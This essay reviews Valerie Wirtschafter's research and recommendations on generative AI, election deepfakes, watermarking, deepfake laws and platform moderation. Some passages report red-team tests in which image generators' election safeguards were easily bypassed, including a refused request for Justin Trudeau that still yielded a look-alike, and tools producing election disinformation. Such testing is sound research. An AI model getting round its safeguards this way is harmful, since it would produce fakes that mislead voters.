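# Valerie Wirtschafter's policy recommendations on AI, election integrity and information manipulation

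## Who Valerie Wirtschafter is, and how large the AI threat has measured

Valerie Wirtschafter is a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, DC. She measures how false and manipulated content spreads online and writes recommendations for the companies, officials and lawmakers who deal with it. Brookings' staff page, *Valerie Wirtschafter*, lists her as a fellow in Foreign Policy and in the institution's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2021 and often works on Latin America, so her writing on AI includes examples from Argentina and Brazil. She usually takes a large body of public material, such as podcast episodes, search results or user comments, and counts things in it.

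Her early subjects had little to do with AI. In January 2022 she and Chris Meserole wrote about how prominent political podcasters had helped spread the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. Two months later she and Jessica Brandt described how well Kremlin propaganda was doing on Google News. Brookings' *Valerie A. Wirtschafter*, a curriculum vitae from June 2024, lists both pieces, along with a 2023 study of crowdsourced moderation on Twitter (with Sharanya Majumder), a January 2024 report on generative AI and elections, and a May 2024 study of Russian state media on TikTok. She turned to chatbots in 2025 and to AI-made footage of the war in Iran in 2026.

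Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made entirely, or substantially altered, with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. None of these terms implies bad intent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* includes the case of a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to read typed messages to voters. An influence operation, by contrast, is an organised effort, often by a state, to sway opinion by deceptive or covert means. Its planners can benefit from a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that poor or planted sources dominate search results and chatbot answers.

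One defence is content provenance, a record attached to a file that shows how people made and edited it. Another is a watermark, an often invisible signal built into AI output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A third is a hash-sharing database, which stores numerical fingerprints of files that one platform has removed so that other platforms can recognise them.

### Counting with Community Notes

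Nobody has a direct count of the synthetic media in circulation. In her January 2024 Brookings report, *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, Wirtschafter gave three reasons: content travels through too many channels, researchers have little access to platform data, and good fakes are increasingly hard to identify. So she used a proxy from X, formerly Twitter.

Community Notes is X's programme in which users write and rate context for posts. For example, if somebody posts a video of a burning warship, a participant might write a note explaining that the clip comes from a video game. An algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their earlier ratings, and X shows the note under the post only if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. Most notes are never shown, but X publishes the data for all of them, so researchers can search their text. Each note records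 that a user thought a post needed correcting, and why. If AI fakes were becoming the main kind of disputed post on X, a growing share of notes should contain words like "deepfake".

As of January 2024, Wirtschafter found AI terms in a little over 1% of the more than 300,000 notes that users had written over the past year, or about 3,000 notes. Her search terms included "deepfake", "generated", "artificial intelligence" in English and Spanish, and product names such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. She left out notes in non-Latin alphabets, 2.2% of the total, and found no missed terms in a random sample of 200 posts marked as unrelated to AI.

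She ran a second count on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Its assessments mentioned AI generation for 6% of the roughly 1,300 claims it had rated false since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. That share is still small, but it is much higher than on X, perhaps because professional fact-checkers choose what to check and a viral deepfake is an obvious candidate. Wirtschafter saw no sign of an "overwhelming flood" in either sample, though her Google News search that month for articles from the past year on generative AI and elections returned about 29,200 results.

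Her next estimate was much higher. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and false footage of the war filled social media within days, including explosions in Tel Aviv, missile strikes on American warships and satellite pictures of wrecked bases in the Gulf. Some of it was old footage from Ukraine or clips from video games, and some was wholly synthetic. In an April analysis for Brookings, Wirtschafter returned to the Community Notes data and found more than 5,000 notes referring to AI-generated content since the war began, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. Such notes made up 1.5% of the total at the time of the 2024 US election, but their share stayed around 7% to 8% for two months in early 2026.

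The climb started before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. If 5,000 notes were 7% or 8% of the total, users wrote roughly 65,000 notes in those weeks, and about 60,000 of them did not mention AI.

### How good the gauge is

A note that mentions AI shows only that a user said AI was involved. Wirtschafter makes this point herself, and thinks some of the 2026 notes probably dismiss true footage as fake. During the war, amateur investigators used supposed detection tools to declare authentic pictures fake, and Grok, X's own chatbot, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes. Volunteers who turn to other chatbots for help may do no better. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular ones between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026)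 reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

The 1% in the 2024 report is not comparable with the 7% to 8% in 2026, because Wirtschafter searched for different words each time. The 2024 list included the bare word "generated" and the Spanish abbreviation "IA", which are not among the terms she gives for 2026. The 2026 list includes "bot", "bots", "gemini" and "palm", which could match a complaint about an automated account or a note about Palm Beach. Only the figures within the 2026 series are comparable with each other, and they rise roughly fivefold, from 1.5% at the 2024 election to 7% to 8% in early 2026. Stray matches probably do not explain that increase. If they were a constant share of all notes, they would inflate the early figure proportionally more than the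 later one, and the real growth would be steeper than the figures show.

Both samples also miss a great deal of content. Wirtschafter regards her 2024 figures as probable undercounts because volunteers and fact-checkers have limited time. Neither source covers private messaging. Notes are also an imprecise way to count fakes, since one notorious fake can attract several notes and a fake that nobody challenges attracts none. The percentages describe disputed content on one platform and the workload of a single American fact-checker, so they do not measure how much of what people see is synthetic.

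Even after those deductions, there is fairly solid evidence that between late 2024 and early 2026, AI went from a marginal to a regular topic in arguments over what was true on X. The notes cannot show how much of the change came from more fakes and how much from more suspicion. The distinction matters a lot for policy, because warning people about fakes is a sensible response to more fakes but may make suspicion worse.

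### The argument against alarm

That worry runs through Wirtschafter's work, and her reasoning starts with the methods deceivers already have. Putting a false caption on a real video costs nothing and needs no AI. In the early weeks of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, much of the misleading imagery was real pictures from other conflicts or from years before. In a June 2024 Brookings podcast interview, *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?*, Wirtschafter called AI "an added bonus" for people who were managing well enough without it.

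The bonus is mostly efficiency. Foreign influence operations used to be recognizable by their bad grammar, repeated wording and profile photographs stolen from strangers. Generative AI fixes the grammar, varies the wording and supplies new faces, and it lets people without the language or technical skills run such operations. Wirtschafter expects this to do the most harm where few people are watching. Many reporters cover presidential races, and they quickly exposed the AI-cloned voice of Joe Biden that told New Hampshire Democrats to skip the 2024 primary, but a county election might not even have a local newspaper to cover it.

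The argument so far is only that AI makes an old problem somewhat worse, but AI can also affect people who never come across a deepfake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence in this way. The liar doesn't need to use the technology, but the audience must have heard of it. Wirtschafter therefore concludes that commentators who exaggerate the quantity of AI fakery help to create that audience. In January 2024 she suggested that generative AI might do its worst damage in places where nobody had used it.

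Her main example is the affair Argentines called "Melcogate". A few days before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, audio recordings spread online in which a man, allegedly Carlos Melconian, spoke crudely about women and offered government jobs in exchange for sex. Patricia Bullrich, one of the candidates, had chosen Melconian as her economy minister. She and her party said the recordings were fabrications, possibly made with "voices and artificial intelligence", and she attacked the journalist who had shared them. Melconian at first kept quiet, but later came close to admitting the voice was his, saying, "Even if it were me, what does this say? Nothing."

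The case illustrates the manoeuvre: Bullrich needed no proof, only a doubt that would last until the vote, and audio is hard to authenticate in a few days. But it is limited evidence, because at the time of Wirtschafter's report nobody had established whether the recordings were genuine, and if they were fake, Bullrich was telling the truth. The episode also doesn't show whether her denial won or kept any votes.

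To support her claim that deepfakes have enlarged the liar's dividend, Wirtschafter relies on a survey experiment. It found that voters became more likely to support a politician implicated in a true scandal when the politician called the story "misinformation". This is the best evidence for her argument because it tests the effect of the denial directly. But it doesn't show that deepfakes have increased that effect, since politicians could call a story misinformation long before ChatGPT. A test of her claim would ideally compare audiences who have been hearing about deepfakes with audiences who have not.

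Others have come to share the concern. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily said that AI-made media does more harm by letting bad actors dismiss something real than by duping people. This concern is in some tension with Wirtschafter's own advice, because in the 2024 interview she also wanted voters to learn that seeing is no longer believing, and a liar who dismisses real evidence relies on voters having learned that. Her answer was to build awareness "without kind of creating that overarching sense of doom" and to gauge the size of the problem accurately.

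### Whether AI has moved elections

By the end of 2024 the cautious side looked right. The Biden robocall had led to criminal charges and a $6 million fine, but the expected wave of deceptive deepfakes "didn't really materialize", as Michigan Public (2024) put it. Much of the AI content in that year's campaigns was memes that nobody tried to pass off as real.

Simon and Altay (2025) made the fullest sceptical case the following summer in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI's influence on election outcomes has been overestimated, and that political scientists had good reason to expect as much. For a flood of AI misinformation to change an election, they reason, AI has to help liars more than it helps honest sources, the content has to reach voters who are already swamped with messages, and it has to persuade them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the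 other two.

Their evidence on persuasion is strong, though most of it isn't about AI. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effect was tiny. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates. If real advertising at that volume has so little effect, it would be hard to sway voters with a deepfake.

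Simon and Altay say that demand limits the reach of misinformation, because the people who consume most of it seek it out and already had more than enough online. They acknowledge that AI content could have a stronger impact in a data void, where it has less competition, and that conversations with chatbots can shift opinions in experiments. But the participants in those experiments were paid, and getting ordinary voters into such conversations is expensive.

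Wirtschafter agrees with much of this, including the observation that a picture taken out of context can already mislead people. They disagree about the liar's dividend, which Simon and Altay list among the common fears they judge overblown, while Wirtschafter considers it the centre of the problem. A meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite, covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay take this as reassurance that voters are hard to fool. It also helps Wirtschafter's case, because people who doubt true news might be rather receptive to a politician who says a real tape is fake.

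The sceptical conclusion should also be held loosely because the data needed to judge AI's influence on the 2024 US election do not exist, as Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* points out. The field experiments make a large effect improbable, but they do not measure what AI did in that election.

In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns used AI on a larger scale than Wirtschafter had seen in 2024 or Simon and Altay in 2025. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September, with no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads. In October the total reached 220 ads and more than $137 million. Xinhua's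 *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) compares that spending with $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle.

These totals are estimates of what sponsors spent on running the ads, so an ad with one AI-enhanced shot counts in full. The project finds its cases partly through press reports and disclaimers, both of which may have become more common since 2024, and its researchers still think they miss many. For scale, Simon and Altay put spending on the entire 2024 election cycle above $15 billion. Even so, flaws in the count cannot plausibly explain the difference between $50,000 and $137 million, so the claim that campaigns hardly use this technology is no longer true.

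The claim that AI hardly changes votes has held up better. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked politicians of the year. PolitiFact described an ad from a group called Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike fake of Talarico says that Jesus was a radical feminist. The group posted six AI ads mocking him within several days. Talarico won the election. Afterward, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that some Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the tools. Republican candidates and their allies had sponsored 80% of the AI ads in the September count, and their party suffered heavy losses.

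This evidence is only suggestive. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a party can lose badly in a bad year even if its advertising works. A candidate's margin in Texas also reflects only votes, not the effects that worry election officials. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey results, presented at a meeting of researchers just before the midterms, in which officials were concerned about the accuracy of the election information AI gives people and whether AI content erodes public trust in the process.

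Wirtschafter's view has changed, but less than the percentages she has reported. In January 2024 she wrote that generative AI had not altered the information landscape as much as people had feared, and that its use would probably grow. In April 2026 she reported that its use had grown to a record and that the trend was unlikely to reverse. She still described AI content as a small part of what people contest on X, and still said it had not derailed the 2024 elections.

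The larger change is in who she thinks is using generative AI, and for what. Her 2024 report described how a hostile government might use it, and by 2026 she was describing how Iran had. Iran was far weaker than its opponents in conventional arms, and had good reason to exaggerate the damage it was doing and to wear down American support for the war. Better generators made such propaganda easy to produce, while platforms had cut back on moderation and the crowdsourced moderation meant to replace it could not be relied on to grow with the need. She has moved from mild scepticism about the prevalence of AI-generated material to concern. She has no new measurement of its effects, because the 2026 figures count disputes over footage and don't measure whether watching it changed anyone's view of the war.

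## What AI developers and lawmakers should do where synthetic media is made

In her January 2024 Brookings report, Wirtschafter first recommended that companies whose tools make synthetic media mark what their generators produce and check who is using the tools to depict candidates. She also recommended that legislators adopt narrow rules on deceptive depictions. She described the technical measures as flawed and thought the recommendations together were unlikely to solve the problem, but she wanted companies to deploy the measures quickly as a first line of defence in a year with many elections.

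### Watermarks and provenance records

An invisible watermark in an image is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. A secret key determines the pattern, and a detector with the key checks whether the pixels match it more closely than chance would explain. In one common design for text watermarks, a secret key selects half of the possible next words, and the model favours those words. A 200-word passage of ordinary prose would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7, so one with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

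Wirtschafter compares a provenance record to a nutrition label. Under the main industry standard, C2PA (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), software signs the record cryptographically and ties it to a fingerprint of the image. Tampering with either leaves a detectable mismatch, but the signature can't prevent anyone from removing the whole record.

Suppose a user asks a participating generator for a picture of an overcrowded polling station. The downloaded file has a visible logo in one corner, a signed record and an invisible watermark. The user takes a screenshot, which saves the picture in a new file without the signed record. The watermark may survive, somewhat degraded, because it is in the pixels. Someone else crops out the logo and reposts the picture to a platform that compresses it again. After a few rounds, the watermark may be too faint to read. Even if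 it is intact, a viewer has to suspect the picture and then find the right company's detector. In the June 2024 Brookings interview, Wirtschafter worried that this might not happen quickly enough.

These signals also depend on the developer taking part. Anyone can download an open model and run a version without a watermark, and some developers may never add one. Wirtschafter warned that people might mistake the output of such models for human work. Watermarking the output of most generators could make that mistake more common. *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025), an account of an expert roundtable, describes the "implied truth effect", in which warning labels on some claims lead readers to assume that unlabelled ones are accurate. Skilled forgers can also make an authentic image look synthetic, which would help a politician who wanted to disown it. A watermark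 is therefore fairly good evidence that an image is synthetic, but viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

Some governments now require what Wirtschafter asked companies to do voluntarily. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since August 2026, requires companies to supply provenance data for the images they generate and offer free public detection tools. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in machine-readable form. It also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally to disclose it, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art. The 2024 text set an August 2026 start date for these rules, but the European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market a few extra months.

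Legal duties have not yet made fakes easy to recognise. After the California law took effect, the Brennan Center repeated its test of whether chatbots could identify AI-made images, and Ahmed reports that they still failed. This is limited evidence against the law, since a company can offer a separate detector without improving its chatbot. But voters who are unsure about a picture may well ask the chatbot. Visible marks have also become less reliable. Gemini put one on its images in the spring of 2026 but had stopped by October.

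### Checks on who depicts a candidate

Wirtschafter also proposed that companies keep a list of current candidates for office worldwide. Users who wanted to depict one of them would have to disclose more information and complete a validation process. Campaigns could still use the tools once they had supplied this information, and companies could more easily trace deceptive content. At the time, OpenAI's rules for developers banned campaign work outright, so her proposal was in one respect more permissive.

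Some companies relied on a simpler safeguard and had their tools refuse to depict named public figures. When Wirtschafter tested an image generator, it refused to depict Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, but she still obtained a picture of somebody who looked very much like him. In 2024 tests reported in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

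More than two years later the safeguards were still weak. In September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris 2026) reported that tests of six popular models showed how easily users could get past their election safeguards. In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle 2026) reported that a rerun of the spring tests on six image generators found real safety improvements at only one company. That company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Meta AI now produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

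Some of the loosening was deliberate. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Gemini had been among the most restrictive models in tests by Columbia University's Tow Center, but allowed realistic pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump after an update to its image generator.

These tests measured refusals, so they can't show how well Wirtschafter's validation process would work, but they do reveal a gap in it. Several of the Brennan Center's convincing fakes depicted no candidate, so a list of candidates would not catch them. They included a bogus federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Similar fakes have been reported in a real election. The Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That’s the point* cites a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that someone used AI during the June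 2026 primary to manipulate footage of ballot counting and stir up fraud claims.

Validation would also do little to stop campaigns that are willing to identify themselves. A party committee could give the company all the information it asked for and then make a deepfake of an opponent. Preventing this would require a further condition, such as the consent of the person depicted, and Wirtschafter did not propose one.

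### Holding tools back and reporting misuse

In the 2024 interview, Wirtschafter praised OpenAI for withholding a tool that could clone a voice from only 15 seconds of speech. A year after announcing the tool, OpenAI still offered it only to a small group of partners. Withholding it gave OpenAI time for safety testing but could not keep voice cloning away from the public. At a U.S. Senate hearing on election deepfakes, a speaker noted that a street magician had made the fake Biden call and that the necessary technology was free online.

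OpenAI took a different approach with its video generator, Sora, releasing it to the public with metadata and watermarks on the clips. The company is relying on these marks instead of withholding the tool, so their weaknesses matter more. A spokesperson for Reality Defender, a detection company, told the Columbia Journalism Review that such markers often aren't enough to confirm whether something is AI-made.

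The other practice she praised, public reporting on misuse, has continued. In October 2026 OpenAI described how Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Outsiders could hardly have found this out, since only the company sees what its users type. But the researcher Darren Linvill said legitimate outlets had been publishing the stories, so OpenAI did not stop the operation before it reached readers. The company also decides which cases to publish, and its reports can't show how many operations it missed.

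### Laws against deceptive depictions

Wirtschafter asked legislators to consider limits on deceptive AI depictions of candidates, especially in local races.

Any such law needs a way to decide whether a recording is fake. Detection software gives a probability, and it can mark a genuine recording as synthetic or pass a fake as genuine. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 disputed recordings, 100 of them synthetic, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 45 genuine recordings, so about a third of the recordings it flagged would be genuine. If the regulator then punished the people who published those 45, it would help suppress some true scandals, which is the worst form of the liar's dividend. Wirtschafter told legislators to take these errors into account, though she didn't explain how.

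The fake Biden call was an easier case because it could be settled without a detector. According to the Munich Security Conference, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received it. The Federal Communications Commission treated the call as illegal spoofing, meaning that the caller had falsified the number on the recipient's screen, and Wirtschafter called this quick enforcement "really promising". The case only partly supports the Washington Examiner piece's further claim that existing law is enough. The commission imposed its $6 million fine without an AI statute, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, of all criminal charges. Caller ID rules also don't cover videos posted on X.

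The number of states with rules on election deepfakes rose from five in 2023 to 26 by early 2026, according to the R Street Institute, which opposes most of these laws on free-speech grounds. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune in March, put the number at 28. In testimony to Vermont legislators, Kuckuk (2025) distinguished bans that apply for a set period before an election, as in Minnesota and Texas, from requirements to disclose the use of AI, which most states have chosen.

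One reason is the First Amendment. A federal court struck down California's 2024 ban on deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of free speech. Compulsory labels may also be vulnerable. Goodman and colleagues recount that, in the litigation over California's laws, the court also worried that labels on parody would burden the speakers and stigmatise their work. Most other states' disclosure laws have yet to face a challenge.

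Congress had still passed no law on AI in political ads when the 2026 campaign began. In her 2024 report, Wirtschafter cited the bipartisan Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that would have banned deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in ads. She noted that ads are a small part of campaigning, and by June she wasn't counting on Congress to act before the election. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule specifically for AI and said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology used. The next attempt may come from the Democrats, who were planning to ban or restrict AI in political ads if they won big in the midterms, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

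Brazil went much further when its electoral court banned election deepfakes in February 2024. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the seat. Wirtschafter praised the ban's clarity but noted that Brazil's speech laws are very different from American ones. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that helps or harms a candidate, even if the person depicted has agreed, so enforcers don't have to argue over whether anyone was deceived. But the Californian with laryngitis who openly campaigned with a cloned voice would probably be breaking the law in Brazil.

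### What a label did in Texas

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second advertisement in which a synthetic James Talarico reads out real tweets from his past. In its announcement the NRSC said it had used AI to "visualize Talarico reading his own words" and had included a disclaimer. But between tweets the synthetic Talarico also praises them, with remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" Dale pointed out in CNN's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that there is no evidence the real Talarico ever said these things.

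The words "AI GENERATED" are on screen for nearly the whole advertisement. They appear in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds, then in smaller, fainter type for more than a minute, then in slightly larger, darker type for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, missed them when he first looked at the video, so most people scrolling on a phone will miss them too.

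Texas's 2019 deepfake law did not apply to the advertisement, which came out almost eight months before the vote. The law carries up to a year in jail but covers only videos published within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* describes attempts to remove the 30-day limit and require clear disclosure. A disclosure bill passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

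A bigger label would address Farid's complaint, but it might not do much to reduce a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced participants even after an explicit warning that it was fake.

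*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a related experiment that helps explain this. A warning strongly affected whether participants thought a video was fake, but had a much smaller effect on whether they thought its information was reliable. Viewers can apparently accept that a video is fake and still partly believe its content.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result when it tested an EU-style AI label on a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 among those who didn't, although 97.8% of the first group remembered the label afterwards. Chatbot conversations differ from attack ads, and none of these experiments measured votes. But together they make it unlikely that labels fail only because they are too small.

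The Talarico label also applied equally to the tweets he wrote and the remarks he didn't make, so even an attentive viewer could not tell them apart, whatever the label's typeface.

### Harm or origin

Wirtschafter ended her 2024 report with the principle that policy should focus on the harm content does, not on whether somebody used generative AI to make it. She had in mind good uses of AI, such as translating a candidate's message for voters who speak another language or helping a poorly funded campaign compete.

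The principle also fits research on deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute looked at 39 election deepfakes whose makers meant to deceive, and estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. One video used stage actors to falsely link Kamala Harris to a hit-and-run, and a law that applies only to AI would not cover it.

State laws differ a lot on this point. Arizona's, as Goodman and colleagues describe it, requires a disclosure on digitally created or manipulated recordings of a person in the 90 days before an election, whether or not they mislead anyone. Indiana lets a candidate sue over an altered recording only if it is materially inaccurate and a reasonable person couldn't tell it was altered. Indiana's law is much closer to Wirtschafter's principle but harder to apply, because a court has to decide whether the recording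 is materially inaccurate and whether a reasonable person would notice the alteration.

Public labels based on origin don't fit the principle well. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people consider content less accurate when it has an AI label. An honest campaign could therefore lose credibility for using AI to translate a leaflet, while a rival who put a false caption on a real photograph would not, because the photograph would have no AI label.

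Watermarks and provenance records are easier to reconcile with it, as long as nobody treats them as conclusive. They preserve a fact about a file, which fact-checkers or courts can weigh with other evidence. A provenance record can also help show that footage is genuine when a politician falsely calls it fake. The most consistent reading of Wirtschafter's proposals is that developers should mark everything they can in machine-readable form, while public warnings should be reserved for misleading content and should identify what is false in it. For the Talarico advertisement, that would mean telling viewers which lines he never said.

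## What platforms and election officials should do once false content spreads

Wirtschafter was advising companies on the spread of false content before she wrote about AI. *Policy recommendations for addressing content moderation in podcasts*, which she wrote with Chris Meserole for Brookings in April 2022, starts from the fact that most podcast apps don't host the shows they play. An app reads a feed from the open web and plays the file, much as a search engine points to other people's pages. It can't remove an episode from the internet, but it chooses what to play and recommend.

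Wirtschafter and Meserole wanted podcast apps to write clear rules for which shows they carry and which they promote. Apple's podcast rules on illegal or harmful content ran to 188 words and banned "mean-spirited" material without defining it. Wirtschafter and Meserole thought an app could reasonably carry some shows that it shouldn't promote, such as one falsely claiming that vaccines cause mass infertility. They also asked for easy ways to report episodes and suggested letting listeners vote on content. They argued that governments should leave lawful speech alone but make large apps disclose how they moderate, what their algorithms promote and who funds the shows.

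They had found electoral misinformation in more than half of the popular political podcast episodes released between the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the apps had recommended those episodes, which is why they called for disclosure. In a later Brookings study, *Audible reckoning*, Wirtschafter traced more than 60% of the false or unsubstantiated claims she identified to ten hosts. If that pattern holds, an app could deal with much of the problem by changing how it recommends a handful of shows.

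In *Tracing the rise of Russian state media on TikTok* (Brookings, May 2024), Wirtschafter tracked 70 Russian state-affiliated accounts. They posted less on TikTok than similar accounts did on Telegram or X, but their average TikTok post drew about 100,000 engagements, 20 times as many as a post on X. Most of these engagements were views, which platforms count differently; without views, the ratio was 13 to 1. She asked TikTok to give researchers more data, called for timely debunking of Kremlin narratives, and warned against abandoning the platform over its Chinese ownership. She also cited research on Twitter in 2016 that found exposure to Russian messages had not meaningfully changed voters' beliefs, so her figures are evidence of reach but not of persuasion.

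In her advice on AI, Wirtschafter repeats her earlier calls for clear rules, moderation by users, quick rebuttals and data for researchers. She mostly leaves out stricter rules for recommendations, though her 2026 analysis for Brookings gives a good reason to revive them. X pays some users according to how many impressions their posts get, and AI videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the Iran war. X said it would suspend payments for 90 days to creators who posted AI war videos without disclosure. But to identify these videos, it relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on Community Notes, which seldom appear.

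### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a newspaper journalist how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Thousands of people, including a former member of parliament, shared the clip. Fact-checkers soon questioned it because of its strange sound, awkward wording and unnatural cadence.

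Slovak law requires media outlets and politicians to stay silent about the election for the last 48 hours before the vote. This restrained the people best placed to debunk the recording, while ordinary users could keep sharing it. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only wholly faked video, so it did not apply to the audio. Fact-checkers eventually got the post labeled on Meta's platforms, but the recording also circulated on platforms with different rules.

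In her January 2024 Brookings report, Wirtschafter drew two proposals from the case. Platforms should close such gaps in their rules, covering audio and images as well as video, and decide whether the rules also apply to partly altered real footage. They should also share information about harmful election fakes, since one company's decision doesn't affect copies on other platforms. Both proposals make sense even if the recording changed no votes. Her evidence shows that it spread widely, but not that it "upended" the election, as she wrote.

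Meta has since addressed that gap, announcing in April 2024 that it would label AI-made audio and images as well as video. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, said in its March 2026 advice, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, that Meta still removes false content only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere directly with political processes. A fake conversation about vote-buying might not meet that test.

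### Sharing fingerprints

Wirtschafter's model for sharing is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose member companies run a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. Each company computes the hashes of files on its own platform and looks for matches in the database, so the companies don't have to exchange the files or any information about who posted them. A similar database for elections could also include fakes from obscure generators whose makers don't cooperate with anyone. In her June 2024 interview with Brookings, she described this as a medium-term project.

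Altered copies are the main technical difficulty. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, but a perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. One simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three of them, so the software could treat pictures with ten or fewer differences as copies. But a mirrored or heavily cropped copy might differ in about half the values, as an unrelated picture would. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also starts to match unrelated pictures.

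Generative AI makes evasion even easier because someone can produce a new clip with the same message, and its fingerprint may not resemble the old one. Fingerprint matching also can't distinguish a deceptive post from a news report that plays the clip to debunk it, so staff would have to check the context before acting.

An exact copy of the counter-terrorism database would not have included the Slovak recording's fingerprint unless a member had removed the recording. That database covers only files that members have removed, and Wirtschafter says the recording was labelled on Meta's platforms. An election version would also need to accept labelled files and let each company apply its own rules to a match.

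Matching can work at scale inside one company. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that Meta applied fact-check labels to 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025. Its software can extend a label to copies of a claim that fact-checkers have already assessed. Meta's version of Community Notes doesn't do this, and it published about 50,000 notes in its first year and a half in the United States. The totals aren't directly comparable, because one fact-check can generate thousands of labels, but the difference matters to users who see later copies of a claim.

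### Moderation by volunteers

A year after suggesting that podcast listeners vote on content, Wirtschafter examined how a similar idea was working on Twitter. In *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Wirtschafter and Majumder analysed 52,000 Community Notes and 1.3 million ratings from 27,000 contributors. Their data ran from the programme's start to February 2023, a few months after Twitter began showing notes to all users.

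The programme improved as it grew. The share of notes that won enough agreement across viewpoints to appear under a tweet rose from 4% before the expansion to 12.5% afterwards, and the gap between the shares of notes that went to liberal and conservative users roughly halved. But about 80% of the nearly 7,000 people who had written notes had never had one rated helpful, and only five had written 50 or more helpful ones.

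The notes also had no visible effect on the people whose tweets received them. About 30% of the tweets with a public note were still online in March 2023, compared with 29% of those whose notes Twitter never displayed. In the week a note appeared, the account that posted the tweet gained a median of about 500 followers. That gain is probably due more to the tweets going viral, which attracts both followers and notes, than to the notes.

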